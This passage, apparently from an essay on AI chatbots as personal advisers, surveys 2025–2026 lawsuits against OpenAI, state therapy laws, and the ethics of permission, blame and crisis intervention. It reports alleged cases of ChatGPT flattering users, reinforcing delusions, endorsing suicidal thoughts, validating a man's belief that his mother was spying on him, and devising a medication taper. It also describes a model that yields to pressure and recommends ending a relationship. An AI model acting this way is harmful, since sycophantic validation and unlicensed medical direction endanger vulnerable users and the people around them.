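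In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases, including *Raine* (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026), in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that lawyers expected 50 or more and that the litigation could last for years.

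Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The states also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and made them dependent. Texas has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

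One case shows how much harm can follow when an adviser accepts a user's account of an absent person. Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* says that, according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate has also sued, so a court may hear her side, though only after her death.

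KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Product liability also concerns whether ChatGPT was defective, not whether one reply was poor advice. And hardly anybody will sue over a quarrel like Ruth's, so the courts will do little about ordinary bad advice.

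Legislators have concentrated on therapy. In 2025 Illinois passed HB 1806, which forbids AI to make therapeutic decisions independently or conduct therapy directly with patients. A licensed professional must oversee any treatment recommendations the AI produces. Bertina and Shakeri report that Nevada also prohibits independent AI therapy, that Utah's rules focus on data protection and transparency, and that many states have no specific rules. Illinois requires a person to answer for the advice only if it counts as therapy. A company can market its product as a wellness tool, and a general chatbot that helps Ruth with an apology probably doesn't break the Illinois law.

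Iftikhar and colleagues suggest that legislators might require certification for any AI system marketed for mental health, with regular audits and a trained professional watching for signs of distress. Such a rule would cover products presented as therapists, but it would be much harder to apply to a general chatbot that someone asks for advice about her sister.

### Permission and blame

People often ask an adviser for permission to do something drastic, such as leave a partner or stop a treatment. When a columnist tells a frightened woman that she is allowed to have friends, he is stating a right she already has, and an AI adviser can state it just as well. Telling her to leave tonight is different, because she may act on his confidence instead of her own and end up in more danger. Wang and colleagues illustrate how a model can move from one to the other with an example in which it first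 helps a user think about a relationship, then recommends ending it after the user keeps pressing.

A company could take responsibility for advice in place of a person where a profession already has standards for the step being advised. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who died have accused ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence. They say it designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures. A doctor who did this would normally know the patient's history and check on her afterwards. A company could employ doctors to do the same and accept liability as a hospital does. Until then, its model shouldn't give permission for a step like this, and a disclaimer doesn't make up for the missing follow-up.

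No profession can certify that someone should leave a marriage or cut off a brother. Neither a company nor a columnist can answer for such a decision, and the columnist will probably never hear how it turned out. Like a careful columnist, an AI adviser can reasonably say what it thinks and what would change its mind. It should be slower to say "do it now", unless waiting is more dangerous than acting.

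Blame is easier for an AI adviser to do without. It can still tell Ruth that she broke a promise and that Nina is entitled to resent it. The company that makes the adviser can take responsibility for whether such judgements are fair, for example by testing whether its model would also clear Nina if she wrote in. But the company can't provide the standing to be indignant with Ruth. If Darwall is right, only someone who could be blamed in return has that standing, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is a party to the quarrel.

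Ruth loses little if the adviser leaves indignation out. Samaritans volunteers don't blame callers either, and the columnist helped by telling her what Nina might be feeling and what to write. A rebuke from a person can show her that somebody takes her seriously enough to be disappointed in her, and that is the main thing she loses. Some people need that, but it is safer coming from a friend who will still be there if the rebuke was unfair.

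### Experience and rescue

A company can't take over any part of speaking from experience. One psychologist in Iftikhar's study might tell a patient who couldn't sleep, "I've had some sleepless nights myself." The remark helps because it is true, and an AI adviser that wrote it would be lying. The adviser can report what other people have said about falling out with a sister, as long as it makes clear that the experience is theirs. It can also suggest a group where Ruth could meet such people. The company is responsible for stopping its model from inventing a past or a professional licence.

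Advisers can still help without sharing personal experience. Samaritans volunteers don't talk about themselves, and many callers find them helpful. But someone newly sober may want to hear from a person who has got through the first month, and an AI adviser can't be that person, however accurate its advice is.

Intervention without consent depends most on who makes the decision. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called *Helping people when they need it most*, which included plans to make it easier for users to reach emergency services. It also said that human reviewers might report users to the police for threatening others, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Its policy for adults at risk of suicide was therefore closer to Trans Lifeline's than to 988's. In September 2025 it announced that it would try to contact the parents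 of suicidal users under 18, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

The courts may push companies towards intervening more often. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Psychotherapists in many American states have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. If judges imposed a similar duty on chatbot companies, the companies would have a strong reason to report users whenever in doubt.

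One peer specialist in Peng's study feared that some chat systems might call the police automatically because "they don't want to be held responsible for anything that could go wrong", and that the police could then endanger the person who had asked for help. The peer specialist preferred a mobile team that includes a peer, and thought the first question should be whether the person is safe.

A company could take on part of a crisis line's responsibility by training staff, working with mobile crisis teams, publishing its policy and recording every intervention. But somebody still has to read the conversation and decide whether the user is in immediate danger or describing an old feeling. A company that intervenes without consent should give that decision to an employee bound by rules like those for 988 counsellors, and tell the user what the employee did and how to complain. Otherwise the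 company could intervene needlessly for fear of a lawsuit, since a family can sue over a death, while a user who has had an unnecessary visit from the police will usually just stop confiding in the chatbot.
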